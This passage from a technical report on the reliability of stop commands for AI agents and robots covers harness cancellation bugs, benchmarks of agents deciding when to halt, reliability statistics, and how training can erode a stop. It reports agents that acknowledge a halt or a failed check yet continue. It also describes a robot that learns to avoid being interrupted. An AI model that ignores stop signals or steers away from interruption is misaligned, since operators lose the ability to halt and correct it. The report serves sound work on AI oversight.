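An agent may have started helper agents, which also have to stop and report who stopped them. The harness may also be waiting to retry a failed request. If the code treats a stop during that wait as another failure, it may, for example, switch to a backup model and continue the task.

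Joshi recommends that when work resumes, the model should read a different message depending on whether a command never ran, didn't finish or was stopped by another agent. If the message is wrong, the agent may repeat something it has already done, which matters much more for a payment than for a write to a log file.

The card summarizes this as five conditions. Joshi marks a condition "Tested" if a test of it passed in his own harness, a desktop program called Crewroom, and "Open" if it is unresolved or false there.

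| After a stop | Status |
|---|---|
| No new tool starts and no new request goes to the model | Tested |
| Open approval requests disappear | Tested |
| Helper agents stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
| The model later reads only what is true | Open |
| The program exits with the correct code after its closing routines | Open |

Joshi found that the open conditions did not hold when he ran Crewroom on a single task from the command line. He pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program, during a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. The harness waited for it to finish, then exited with code 0, which normally means success. The same thing happened in all three attempts.

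The harness would have incorrectly shown the operator a stopped agent, marked the command as incomplete in the model's input, and reported success to any script that had launched it. The card's first condition held throughout, because it forbids starting new tools but does not cover a tool that is already running. A builder who adopts the card should add a deadline by which the running command must end.

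Stopping worked better than with Ctrl-C when the harness process itself died, which also ended the command in all three attempts. Timeouts had the same weakness as Ctrl-C. A command with a 3-second limit was reported as timed out but kept the turn going for 45 seconds.

Joshi's test for the card is worth copying. A script stands in for the model and holds its reply open, so the tester can press Stop before a request goes out, in the middle of a reply, during an approval question, while a tool is running or during a retry. The tester then checks that no process is still running. Joshi repeats the stops during approval questions and slow closing routines thirty times, because failures that depend on timing may not appear on the first attempt. One of his stop tests failed once in ten runs, and he never found the cause.

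"Tested" is a modest label here because Joshi built the harness, wrote the conditions and graded the results with no second rater, and most of the tests used a scripted model. He says the label applies only to his own harness. The failures are probably more useful, since anyone can try the same 30-second command in another harness.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured gaps in how agent frameworks, the ready-made software on which people build agents, enforce cancellations and time limits. The paper notes that a better-designed framework would help new agents but not those already in use. It proposes a gate outside the framework, through which every action with an outside effect must pass. The gate uses fencing, a technique from distributed databases. Each permission to act has a number, and a cancellation invalidates the old numbers. If a leftover process tries to send an email a minute after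 the stop, the gate blocks it because its number is out of date.

A gate can't recall work that another company's computer has already accepted. MCP Tasks and A2A, two protocols that agents use to hand over long-running jobs, let the sender ask to cancel a job. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes these cancellations as cooperative and notes that remote work can't be rolled back instantly once it has advanced. Withdrawing the agent's login credentials isn't enough either, because the job may have started further jobs or scheduled later ones under their own permissions. A complete stop has to trace all of these, so the halt state of an agent that hands out jobs should include a list of them.

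### Changing the task instead of ending it

Operators often interrupt an agent to change its task slightly rather than to end it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map service. About 60% of the way through the agent's original run, a message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail, but none of the messages was an instruction to stop.

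When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. The three models from other companies completed between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

These rates don't measure how often the agents would obey a plain stop, which requires no new plan. The failures are more relevant to resuming work after a stop. In one task, the user changed the starting point while the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. The agent that failed this task acknowledged the change but left the old address in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. Like the agents that noted Munirathinam's halt after finishing their work, it registered the message but didn't act on it. An agent that resumes after a stop faces the same risk, because forms, open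 pages and half-edited files may still contain work based on the old instructions.

### When the agent has to decide for itself

A stop signal is needed only when someone outside the agent sees a reason to stop. An agent that detected such reasons itself would need fewer signals, and several tests from 2026 measure how well current models detect them.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control. At certain points the agent has to check whether the next analysis is justified. For example, a factory may want to know whether its parts vary too much, but if the measuring gauge causes more than 30% of the variation, the answer is worthless. The agent should then stop or take another route. Most of these decision points come in two versions with different data, one where continuing is right and one where it is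 wrong, so an agent can't score well by always stopping.

On the paired decisions, the agents were right 92% of the time when they should have continued but only 19% of the time when they should not have. They often continued despite having evidence against it, and in 174 cases an agent correctly computed the failed check and then ran the analysis that the check ruled out.

The 19% comes from a harsh measure that counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Human experts who read a sample of the reports judged about half of the stop-or-divert decisions acceptable. By either measure, the agents were worse at stopping than at continuing.

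The agents may have carried on because they treated only a finished analysis as completing the task. To test this, Peng and colleagues added an instruction that a justified stop counts as completing the task and that invalid work earns no credit. Twelve of the 13 models then stopped correctly more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved most, with its share of correct stops rising from 23% to 79%, but its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The other models improved less at stopping. Five of them got slightly better at continuing correctly, one didn't change, and the rest got worse by 1 to 4 percentage points.

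For Astra, the trade-off is worse than it looks from the percentages, because each full run has 52 decisions where the agent should stop or divert and 248 where it should continue. The instruction produced about 29 more correct stops and about 37 fewer correct continuations. Some of those 37 probably follow from a single mistake, since an agent that quits early never reaches the later decisions. The trade-off might still be acceptable in a factory where a bad analysis leads to shipping faulty parts.

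A follow-up on 32 tasks stated the statistical rules outright. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which permission hadn't helped, rose from 19% to 44% correct stops and continued correctly as often as before. Astra's rate of correct continuations fell by 42 percentage points. Because the same instruction can improve one model's judgement and worsen another's, an operator would have to test each instruction on each model.

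Permission to answer without evidence can change how often an agent stops but not improve the timing, and this is clearer in a smaller model. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched for answers with tools that sometimes kept returning nothing useful. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier when it had this permission, but whether it stopped didn't depend on what it had found.

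Coding agents also tend to stop late when nothing is wrong. *Termination Lag* (2026) compared when an agent first had a correct fix with when it quit. Across the main settings, the median share of steps taken after the correct fix was between 35% and 60%. Agents spent most of those steps checking and exploring, which is reasonable when they can't be sure the fix is right, but later edits sometimes broke it.

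Asking the agent whether it has finished doesn't help much. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) put that question to a coding agent when its work first passed one of its own tests. The agent chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In most of the rest it ignored the question and ran another check, although 61–72% of the fixes it kept working on already passed the hidden tests. Instructing the agent in advance to submit as soon as its fix worked cut costs by 8.4%, and an external stopping rule saved another 36%.

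An external limit can become the agent's reason for stopping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, agents that knew they had eight actions typically gave up on a useless source and answered at the eighth. Raising the limit to sixteen delayed their answers to the sixteenth action, after about twice as many searches and with no more success.

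## Measuring reliability over repeated commands

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs of the same server check. A tester who sent it only one halt command would probably have seen it obey, and couldn't have distinguished its stop from one that fails once in a million commands. To find out how often a stop works, a tester has to send many commands that vary in the ways real ones will.

### A test procedure

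The tester should send stop commands at random times, because regular intervals can coincide with the robot's stride, as they may have done in the half-cheetah test. If the stop fails during one particular tenth of the stride, regular commands might fall in that tenth every time or never, whereas about 12 of 120 random commands would fall in it. If the stop fails during only 1% of the stride, all 120 random commands would miss that part with probability 0.30. If the designer suspects that stopping is difficult at a particular moment, such as when the robot lands on one leg, the tester can send extra commands at that moment and count them separately.

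The distribution of the random waiting times matters if the agent has any memory. If the signal always comes between 5 and 10 seconds after the last one, an agent that has run for 9 seconds can expect it within the next second, and a policy trained on that pattern might slow down in anticipation. With exponentially distributed waiting times, the time elapsed doesn't help predict the time remaining. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019), which covers experiments on how people and animals stop an action, suggests the same distribution for spacing the trials of very simple tasks.

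The tester should run part of the test without a signal, to count false stops and to notice if the robot has learned to move slowly. People also slow down when they expect a stop signal, which is why Verbruggen and colleagues recommend sending it on only 25% of trials. The tester should also apply the rule for scoring a halt to random moments without a signal. If the robot meets the rule at 2% of those moments because it has stalled or fallen, some of its apparent successes are probably accidents too.

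Stop commands should reach the robot on different slopes, at different speeds, and with different loads and battery levels. For a language-model agent, the conditions might include waiting for the model's reply, running a command or supervising helper agents. Drawing all the conditions at random for each run is better than varying one at a time, which can miss bad combinations such as a heavy load on a downhill slope.

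Each run should include several stops and releases, because some faults appear only after the first stop, and a tester who restarts the simulation after every stop would miss them. Many speed controllers add up the difference between the desired and actual speed over time, and push harder as the sum grows. If such a controller keeps adding while a robot with a desired speed of 2 metres per second is stopped for 10 seconds, the sum reaches 20 metres. On release, the robot may lurch forward, and the next stop command then has to halt it from an unusually high speed.

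The scoring rule should define the halt and specify which trials to discard before testing begins. A tester can reasonably discard a trial because the robot fell before the signal if the rule provides for it, but not if the tester looks for such reasons only after failures. Verbruggen and colleagues likewise ask researchers to set exclusion criteria before collecting data and to report how many participants they excluded.

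Testers also need to set the number of trials in advance. A stop signal that fails on 2% of commands has about a 9% chance of completing 120 commands without a failure. A tester who keeps repeating the 120-command batch therefore has a 60% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures within ten attempts.

A test that sends stop commands at random times can misjudge how reliable the stop will be in use, because operators press the button when something looks wrong. Suppose a stop fails on 0.1% of commands in ordinary running but on 20% while the robot is stumbling, and the robot stumbles 1% of the time. Random commands would give a failure rate of about 0.3%. If half of the operators' commands come during a stumble, the rate in use is about 10%. Unless the tester knows when operators press the button, it is safer to report the two failure rates separately.

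### How much a clean record proves

If a stop fails with probability $p$ at each command, and failures are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ commands is $(1-p)^n$. A stop that works 99% of the time would therefore show no failures in more than a third of 100-command tests, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

To find what a clean record rules out, the tester can look for the failure rate at which that record would have been only 5% likely:

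$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This $p_{\text{max}}$ is the one-sided 95% upper bound. After 120 clean trials it is 2.5%, because a stop with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of 120-trial tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written mainly for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley. A surgeon who has done 20 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 14%.

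Supporting a claim that a stop works 99.9% of the time takes 2,995 trials without a failure. At one minute each, they take about 50 hours, which is easy in simulation but expensive with a physical robot that might fall. If one trial fails, the tester can still support the claim with about 4,740 trials in total, but only if the test plan allowed for a failure in advance.

The rule also works for false stops, with hours in place of trials. If a robot runs for 100 hours without a false stop, the upper bound on the rate is 3 per 100 hours. A robot that works eight hours a day could still have a false stop about every four days.

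Comparing two stops takes more trials than people often expect. Suppose a wired stop and a trained stop each get 120 trials, and the wired stop never fails while the trained one fails three times. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would still come from the trained stop about one time in eight. Giving both robots the same commands from the same starting states makes the comparison more sensitive, because neither gets easier trials.

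These bounds ignore how the stop works, which an engineer often knows. The structure of Munirathinam's interceptor, for example, is much stronger evidence of reliability than its 120 clean runs.

### When commands fail together

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but stop commands within a single run are seldom independent. Suppose a tester gives 120 commands in ten runs of 12, and each run takes place on a different floor. If the floor's grip determines whether the robot can stop, all 12 commands in a run succeed or fail together. The test then contains only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 2.5%.

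The floor usually influences the result without deciding it, so the right bound lies between these figures. A cautious tester can treat each run as one trial that fails if any stop in it fails. Spreading the same 120 commands over 40 runs of three reduces the worst case to 7%.

Results can also drift over successive trials. Nelson, Boucher and colleagues found in *Nonindependent and nonstationary response times in stopping and stepping saccade tasks* that when people and monkeys had to cancel eye movements, their response times within a session were neither independent nor stable. Robots and software agents can drift too, because motors warm up, batteries run down, and a language model's conversation grows longer with every step.

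A cause of failure that all the runs share is harder to deal with, because adding more runs doesn't reveal it. Ten robots with identical weights have the same weaknesses, so testing all ten may reveal little more about the policy than testing one.

### How safety engineering rates a stop

Engineers who build emergency valves and shutdown systems rate them by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function doesn't work when something calls for it. Many such systems sit idle for years and may break without anyone noticing. If a part breaks at a rate of $\lambda$ times per year and someone tests it every $T$ years, a break goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so

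$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

This formula applies to the stop button with a cut wire, which didn't work roughly 1.5% of the time. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, applies it to an emergency valve with 0.016 dangerous failures per year. If the plant shuts down for a full test every four years, the PFD is $0.016 \times 4 / 2 = 0.032$, or about one failed demand in 31.

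A partial test every three months would reveal some faults, such as a valve that has stuck open, but not others, such as a valve that doesn't close fully. It would lower the PFD to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 0.014, because the faults they miss could still go undetected for four years. A robot's owner has the same problem if they check every morning that the stop message arrives but never check that the robot stops.

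IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, level 4 being the strictest. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists the ranges for probability of failure on demand (PFD) in IEC 61511, the version for process plants. The last column applies the rule for clean records to the upper end of each range.

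| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 29,956 |

HSE's valve reaches level 1, but no number of trials is enough to reach a level, because the standard also sets requirements for how a company designs and develops the system.

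The standard has two columns of failure rates because a stop that people use often has more chances to fail. The PFD column is for functions that face a demand at most once a year. If HSE's valve has to close once every ten years, it fails to close about once every 310 years. If people stop a warehouse robot ten times a day and the stop fails on one command in a thousand, its PFD is much lower than the valve's, but it still fails between three and four times a year.

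When a stop is used often, the number of dangerous failures per hour is the more useful measure. If each failed stop counts as a dangerous failure, the warehouse robot has about 0.0004 per hour, roughly forty times the limit even for level 1. To reach that level, its stop would have to fail less than once in about 42,000 commands, and a tester would need roughly 125,000 trials without a failure to support the claim.

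Lundteigen and colleagues show that the PFD becomes awkward to use as demands become more frequent. In their example, an automatic valve must open when gas pressure gets too high. With two demands a year, the valve needs about 3.6 tests a year to keep accidents within the tolerable rate. With 20 demands a year, it needs 36. If the tolerable rate is ten times lower, the valve with 20 demands needs 359 tests a year, almost one a day, and the testing would wear it out. They recommend giving some credit for real demands that the system handled correctly.

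That makes sense for the warehouse robot, because workers test most of the stop mechanism every time they use it. However, routine stops are probably easier than emergency stops, so a year of routine stops is weak evidence of how well the robot would stop on a wet ramp with a full load.

A single fault can disable both a stop and its backup. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives formulas that allow for this. If one leaves out repair times and the faults that the system detects by itself, the formula for two parts, either of which is enough, becomes

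$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta \lambda T}{2}$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of failures with a common cause. Two of HSE's valves that always failed independently would have a PFD of about 1 in 730. If 10% of failures affect both valves, the PFD rises to about 1 in 230, and common causes account for three quarters of it. For an agent, two stop programs on the same server have a common cause of failure in the server.

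### What testing cannot establish

The approximation $\lambda T/2$ applies to parts that break. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software doesn't wear out, so its faults are present from the beginning. It fails when an input triggers one of them, and the failures look random only because the inputs are. A trained policy with fixed weights fails the same way, so a monthly test that always uses the same easy pose will never find a fault in its response to a difficult one.

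Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a limit designers sometimes set for aircraft. A program that just meets this limit runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

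Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each fix also creates a new program, so failure-free trials of the old one don't strictly count towards the new one's record. The same applies to a policy after further training.

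Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception that could include some stop signals. The testing time depends on how often the system receives an input in use and how quickly a tester can try one:

$$\text{expected test time} = \frac{R K t}{P}$$

Here $R$ is the time per test, $K$ is the number of inputs per hour of use, $t$ is the mission length in hours, and $P$ is the acceptable probability of failure. With ten inputs per second and a tenth of a second per test, the formula gives an expected time of a million years. If the input comes only once a month, the expected time falls to 16 days.

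They doubt that this helps much in practice, because systems can be slow to process each input and someone has to judge whether each answer is right. A simulated stop largely avoids both difficulties, since a program can run many simulations at once and apply the scoring rule automatically. The 16 days correspond to about 14 million commands, and reaching 95% confidence with no failures would take three times as many. But all those trials would still be in the simulator, and no physical robot could repeat them.

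Combining several unreliable programs doesn't avoid the problem either. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently. The same could easily happen with two learned monitors that both watch for a failed stop, especially if they were trained on the same recordings.

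Short tests can miss such joint failures. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

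Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Testing a stop signal can reasonably support a claim of 99% or 99.9% reliability. Anyone who needs much more has to argue from the structure, as with a gate, and use tests to check the argument's assumptions.

### The race between an action and a stop

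Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people cancel an action they have already begun to prepare. In the stop-signal task, a participant sees an arrow and presses the matching left or right key as quickly as possible. On about a quarter of the trials, a stop signal appears shortly after the arrow, and the participant has to try not to press either key. The time between the arrow and the stop signal is called the stop-signal delay.

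Logan and Cowan (1984) explained the results as a race. The arrow starts a process that leads to the key press, and the signal starts another that leads to stopping. Whichever finishes first determines what the participant does. If the stop signal comes after a delay $d$ and stopping takes a time $s$, the participant fails to stop whenever the action takes less than $d + s$:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid d) = P(T_{\text{go}} < d + s)$$

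$T_{\text{go}}$ is the time the action takes when nobody interrupts it. For example, suppose action times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and stopping takes 200 milliseconds. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, the stop finishes at 450 milliseconds, half a standard deviation below the mean, when 31% of actions are already complete. With a delay of 350 milliseconds, the stop finishes at 550 milliseconds, when 69% are complete.

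| Delay (ms) | Failures if stopping takes 200 ms | Failures if stopping takes 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 250 | 31% | 7% |
| 300 | 50% | 16% |
| 350 | 69% | 31% |

The failure rate of a stop therefore depends on when the signal is sent, even if the stop mechanism never changes. A tester who always sent the signal at the start of the action would have an 85% chance of seeing no failures in 120 trials. If the tester always sent it 350 milliseconds later, the same mechanism would fail in about 83 of 120.

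A successful stop leaves no key press to time, so psychologists must infer the stopping time. In many experiments, the program lengthens the delay by 50 milliseconds after every successful stop and shortens it by 50 after every failure, which drives the failure rate towards 50%. In the example, the failure rate is 50% at a delay of 300 milliseconds. The stop then finishes at the median action time of 500 milliseconds, so stopping must take 200 milliseconds.

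If the failure rate isn't exactly 50%, Verbruggen and colleagues recommend a slightly different calculation. With 200 ordinary trials and a failure rate of 45%, the researcher takes the 90th fastest action time and subtracts the average delay.

Engineers usually don't need to infer the stopping time, because a robot or a harness can record when its stop took effect. The formula is more useful to them for prediction. They can record how long an action takes during normal work, measure the stopping time separately, and calculate how often a signal will come too late at each delay. They can then check the prediction with a modest number of real stop commands.

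The calculation has to use the time at which the action becomes irrevocable. *The Point of No Return* (Logan, 2015) discusses this point as a basic limit on control. If nothing can halt the last 50 milliseconds of each action in the example, the point of no return comes at 450 milliseconds on average, and a signal with a delay of 250 milliseconds fails 50% of the time instead of 31%. A payment reaches this point when the bank accepts the order, which may be well before the agent receives a confirmation.

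### When the race model fits a machine

The race model fits best when the action has a definite end and something outside the policy carries out the stop. One example is a robot arm about to drop a part into a press, if a separate circuit cuts the arm's power. Another is an agent about to send an email while an operator reaches for the harness's stop button. In both cases, the stop takes about the same time whatever the policy is doing.

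The race model doesn't apply to a robot running over an open floor, because running has no end point that the robot could reach before it stops. Its tester should record the stopping latency and compare it with the deadline. If there is a ledge ahead, the model applies again, and the action ends when the robot reaches the ledge. But a faster robot reaches the ledge sooner and also takes longer to stop.

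The formula assumes that the stop signal does not change how long the action itself would take. Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) call this context independence in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*. The assumption is plausible for a separate power switch but doubtful for a cooperative stop, because the signal enters the same network that computes the action. A language model that reads a stop message may write a longer reply before its next tool call, even if it makes the call anyway.

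Engineers can test for this by comparing the average time of actions that escape the stop with the average for all actions. If the signal doesn't affect the action, the escaped actions must be faster on average, because only fast ones beat the stop. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in the example, escaped actions should average about 386 milliseconds, compared with 500 for all actions. If they average 520, the signal must be slowing the action down, and the formula's predictions are unreliable.

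Bissett and colleagues made this comparison in 14 datasets with 675 people. When the signal came less than 200 milliseconds after the arrow, the escaped actions were on average slower than ordinary ones, which an independent race can't produce. About half of all stop signals came that early. Leaving them out shortened the estimated stopping times in 24 of 25 experimental conditions.

The test can miss milder violations. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data*, a critique of a large American study of adolescents, reports that escaped actions averaged 456 milliseconds and ordinary ones 543, as the race model predicts. But the escaped actions were slower for 524 of the 8,464 participants. The experiment also removed the arrow when the stop signal appeared, so participants had less time to see which key to press. A robot could have the same problem if its stop signal covered part of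 the camera image.

The formula also requires the two processes to be independent within each trial, unless the stopping time is constant. They may be dependent if they share a processor. Suppose the stopping time averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50, and the signal comes 50 milliseconds after the action starts. If the two times are independent, about 1.3% of stops fail. If they have a correlation of −0.8, so that the stop tends to be slow when the action is fast, about 4% fail. At a delay of 250 milliseconds, the same correlation raises the failure rate only from 33% to 36%. Dependence therefore increases the failure rate by a larger proportion at short delays, where failures are rarer.

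For people, shared resources are a likely explanation. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* argues that acting and stopping draw on the same limited capacity. In *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia*, Wiecki and Frank (2018) simulated a brain circuit in which stopping interacts directly with action selection. The circuit holds movements back by default, and a burst of activity in one region temporarily makes every movement harder to release. A wired stop that suppresses all joint commands works similarly, so its tester shouldn't assume that stopping and acting race independently.

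Some stops fail because the stopping process never starts, which psychologists call a trigger failure. A signal can get lost, or a policy can ignore it. In the example, a 5% rate of trigger failures would raise the failure rate at a delay of 250 milliseconds only from 31% to 34%, and a tester might blame the timing. Sending some signals at the start of the action separates the two causes. At a delay of 0, a working stop almost always finishes before the action does, so a failure rate of 5% there must come almost entirely from signals that had no effect, and a faster stopping process would not fix those failures.

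## Keeping the stop working while the agent learns

Test results apply only to the agent as it was when tested. If the agent keeps learning, the stop can fail later because training has changed the weights that carry the signal, because interruptions have distorted what the agent learned, or because the agent has gained actions that the stop doesn't cover. Preventing one of these problems doesn't prevent the others. For example, a gate has no weights for training to change, but an agent that people repeatedly halt with a gate may learn to avoid the places where they halt it.

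### Whether hand-set weights keep their meaning

Tjoa and Guan set their weights by hand and then trained them, so their networks would lose their main advantage if training scrambled the weights. They think training mostly doesn't do this. A design that already works has a fairly low loss, so its weights may be near a local minimum, where any small change increases the loss. A short training run would then move the weights only slightly, and each would keep roughly its original meaning. Tjoa and Guan offer this as an intuition and say they have no proof.

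Their grid-navigation task is the best test of it. A robot must cross a map of dirt and grass tiles to reach a target within 36 steps. Its network has only 180 trainable weights, arranged in 3×3 blocks that start with 1 in the centre and 0.1 everywhere else. After one pass through 4,096 training maps, the centre weight was still the largest in every block of the robots they examined most closely, so in that sense the weights kept their meaning.

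The robots' performance was less stable. The table gives the share of 4,096 test maps on which each robot reached the target, before and after training.

| Setting | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.767 → 0.856 | 0.765 → 0.845 | 0.763 → 0.817 | 0.760 → 0.868 |
| Stronger pull towards the target | 0.862 → 0.941 | 0.871 → 0.589 | 0.874 → 0.930 | 0.863 → 0.422 |
| Stronger pull, lava on the map | 0.826 → 0.893 | 0.821 → 0.893 | 0.819 → 0.837 | 0.823 → 0.762 |
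| The same, without lava avoidance | 0.841 → 0.884 | 0.850 → 0.909 | 0.844 → 0.868 | 0.835 → 0.907 |

Thirteen of the sixteen robots improved and three got worse, one of them by 44 percentage points. With so many test maps, even the smallest of the three drops is far too large to be due to chance.

Inspecting the weights was not a reliable way to tell which robots had failed. Tjoa and Guan describe the weights of the robot that fell from 0.871 to 0.589 as standard-looking. They also found successful robots whose weights had quite different patterns, and they warn against drawing any conclusions from the patterns. Certifying these robots by checking that their weights still looked right would have passed at least one bad robot and might have rejected some good ones. Inspection will rarely be easier than it was here, with only 180 numbers to check and a known starting value for each.

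Small changes in weights can cause large changes in behaviour. The robot usually moves to the neighbouring tile with the highest score, so if two tiles score 0.51 and 0.50, a shift of 0.02 can reverse its choice. The local minimum is also a minimum of the training loss, which may differ from what the designer wants. In this task, the loss falls when the robot gives its own plans higher scores, even if it reaches the target less often. Similarly, a controller trained further for speed could settle near a minimum that is good for running but unrelated to halting.

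### Calculating from the weights, or freezing them

Reading the weights is more useful if the reader calculates something from them. In the half-cheetah's network, the stable-pose neurons xS and zS and their inverses drive the joints, and all four outputs lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out the backswing neuron, the drive at one joint is

$$d = w_1\,\text{xS} + w_2(1-\text{xS}) + w_3\,\text{zS} + w_4(1-\text{zS})$$

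In any pose, the drive is at most the larger of $w_1$ and $w_2$ plus the larger of $w_3$ and $w_4$. With invented weights of 1, 3, 0.5 and 2, the limit is 5. Suppose the inhibitor neuron outputs 0.96 and subtracts from the drive with a weight of 5.5. It can cancel a drive of up to 5.28, so it silences the joint in every pose. If training then raises the second weight from 3 to 3.4, the limit rises to 5.4 and the inhibitor is no longer guaranteed to silence the joint, although the weights look much the same.

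A program can repeat this calculation after every training update, and the result covers poses that no test has reached. It's a good check for a small controller like this one, but in a large trained network, limits calculated layer by layer are usually too loose to prove anything.

The designer can instead freeze the stop pathway by excluding its weights from training. In the example, freezing the inhibitor's weight at 5.5 would not have helped, because training changed a different weight. Freezing protects the stop only if no trainable part can outweigh the frozen part or act after it. A frozen multiplication by zero in the network's last layer meets this condition because it works like a gate.

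Direct experiments on frozen stop pathways are hard to find, but a study of language models comes close. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to suppress their learned refusal of harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models by training them further on new examples. On average, the models refused 90% of harmful test requests before the edit, 6% after it and 61% after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Yet across all the experiments, fine-tuning reversed only about 0.4% of the edit itself, so refusal returned through other changes to the weights that bypassed the edit.

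A wired inhibitor also suppresses a behavior the network can still produce. Further training could restore the running through other connections without changing any weight on the stop pathway. This risk is probably smaller for the half-cheetah, because a controller with a few dozen weights has far fewer alternative routes than a language model. Even so, unchanged weights on the pathway are not enough to show that the stop still works.

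Refusals came back even though Glass and colleagues estimate that only about one training example in a thousand contained one. When they fine-tuned the edited models by reinforcement learning instead, the edit kept 98% of its effect, but they used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves the edit better. A second edit, which shortened the models' answers, survived fine-tuning on ordinary instructions in three models but lost most or all of its effect in the other two. Glass and colleagues advise developers to retest an embedded behaviour after any further training.

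### Fine-tuning and trained responses

A language-model agent stops in response to a message because its developers trained it to. Refusing harmful requests is a similar trained response, since both require the model to depart from what the conversation seems to call for. Researchers have measured how fine-tuning affects refusal much more often than how it affects stopping.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, so their safety weakened even though all the original weights were frozen. A version of LoRA that restricted the updates to interfere less with the structure behind refusals preserved much more of the models' safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific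 Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) treats the loss of safety as a known problem and proposes to repair it by transferring the relevant structure from the original model's weights.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), by contrast, found that fine-tuning on a small set of ordinary harmless examples did not raise the model's score for harmful answers, which was 1.01 before and 1.00 after. Safety eroded when the examples taught the model to answer requests it would originally have refused, and the paper links the damage to how often that happened.

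For a stop, the equivalent would be training sessions in which somebody tells the agent to stop and it carries on. A developer who trains on successful sessions could easily include some, because an agent that ignores a stop message and finishes the job may look successful. Searching the data for such sessions takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't replace a test, because the maths problems in *RefusalGuard* presumably gave the models nothing to refuse and training on them still did damage.

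*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a before-and-after test that would suit a stop signal with few changes. It measures refusal on 420 harmful prompts, and on 350 harmless ones to check whether the model has started refusing too much. Training results vary, so the experiment repeats training five times, each with a new random start and a new sample of the data. Within each repeat, all the training methods use the same sample so that differences in the data don't favour one of them.

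A language model from a different family judges the answers, because searching for set phrases misses refusals that a fine-tuned model words differently. A test of stopping could replace the harmful prompts with stop messages and use ordinary messages containing the word "stop" as a control for false stops.

### How interruptions change what an agent learns

Even if training never changes the stop, using it can affect the agent's behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot therefore earns an average of only 0.5 for going outside, so it learns to stay inside and sort, although the designer considers the outdoor work more important.

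Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is likely to introduce a new bias. The remaining outdoor trips would all be in dry weather, so the robot would learn that it never rains.

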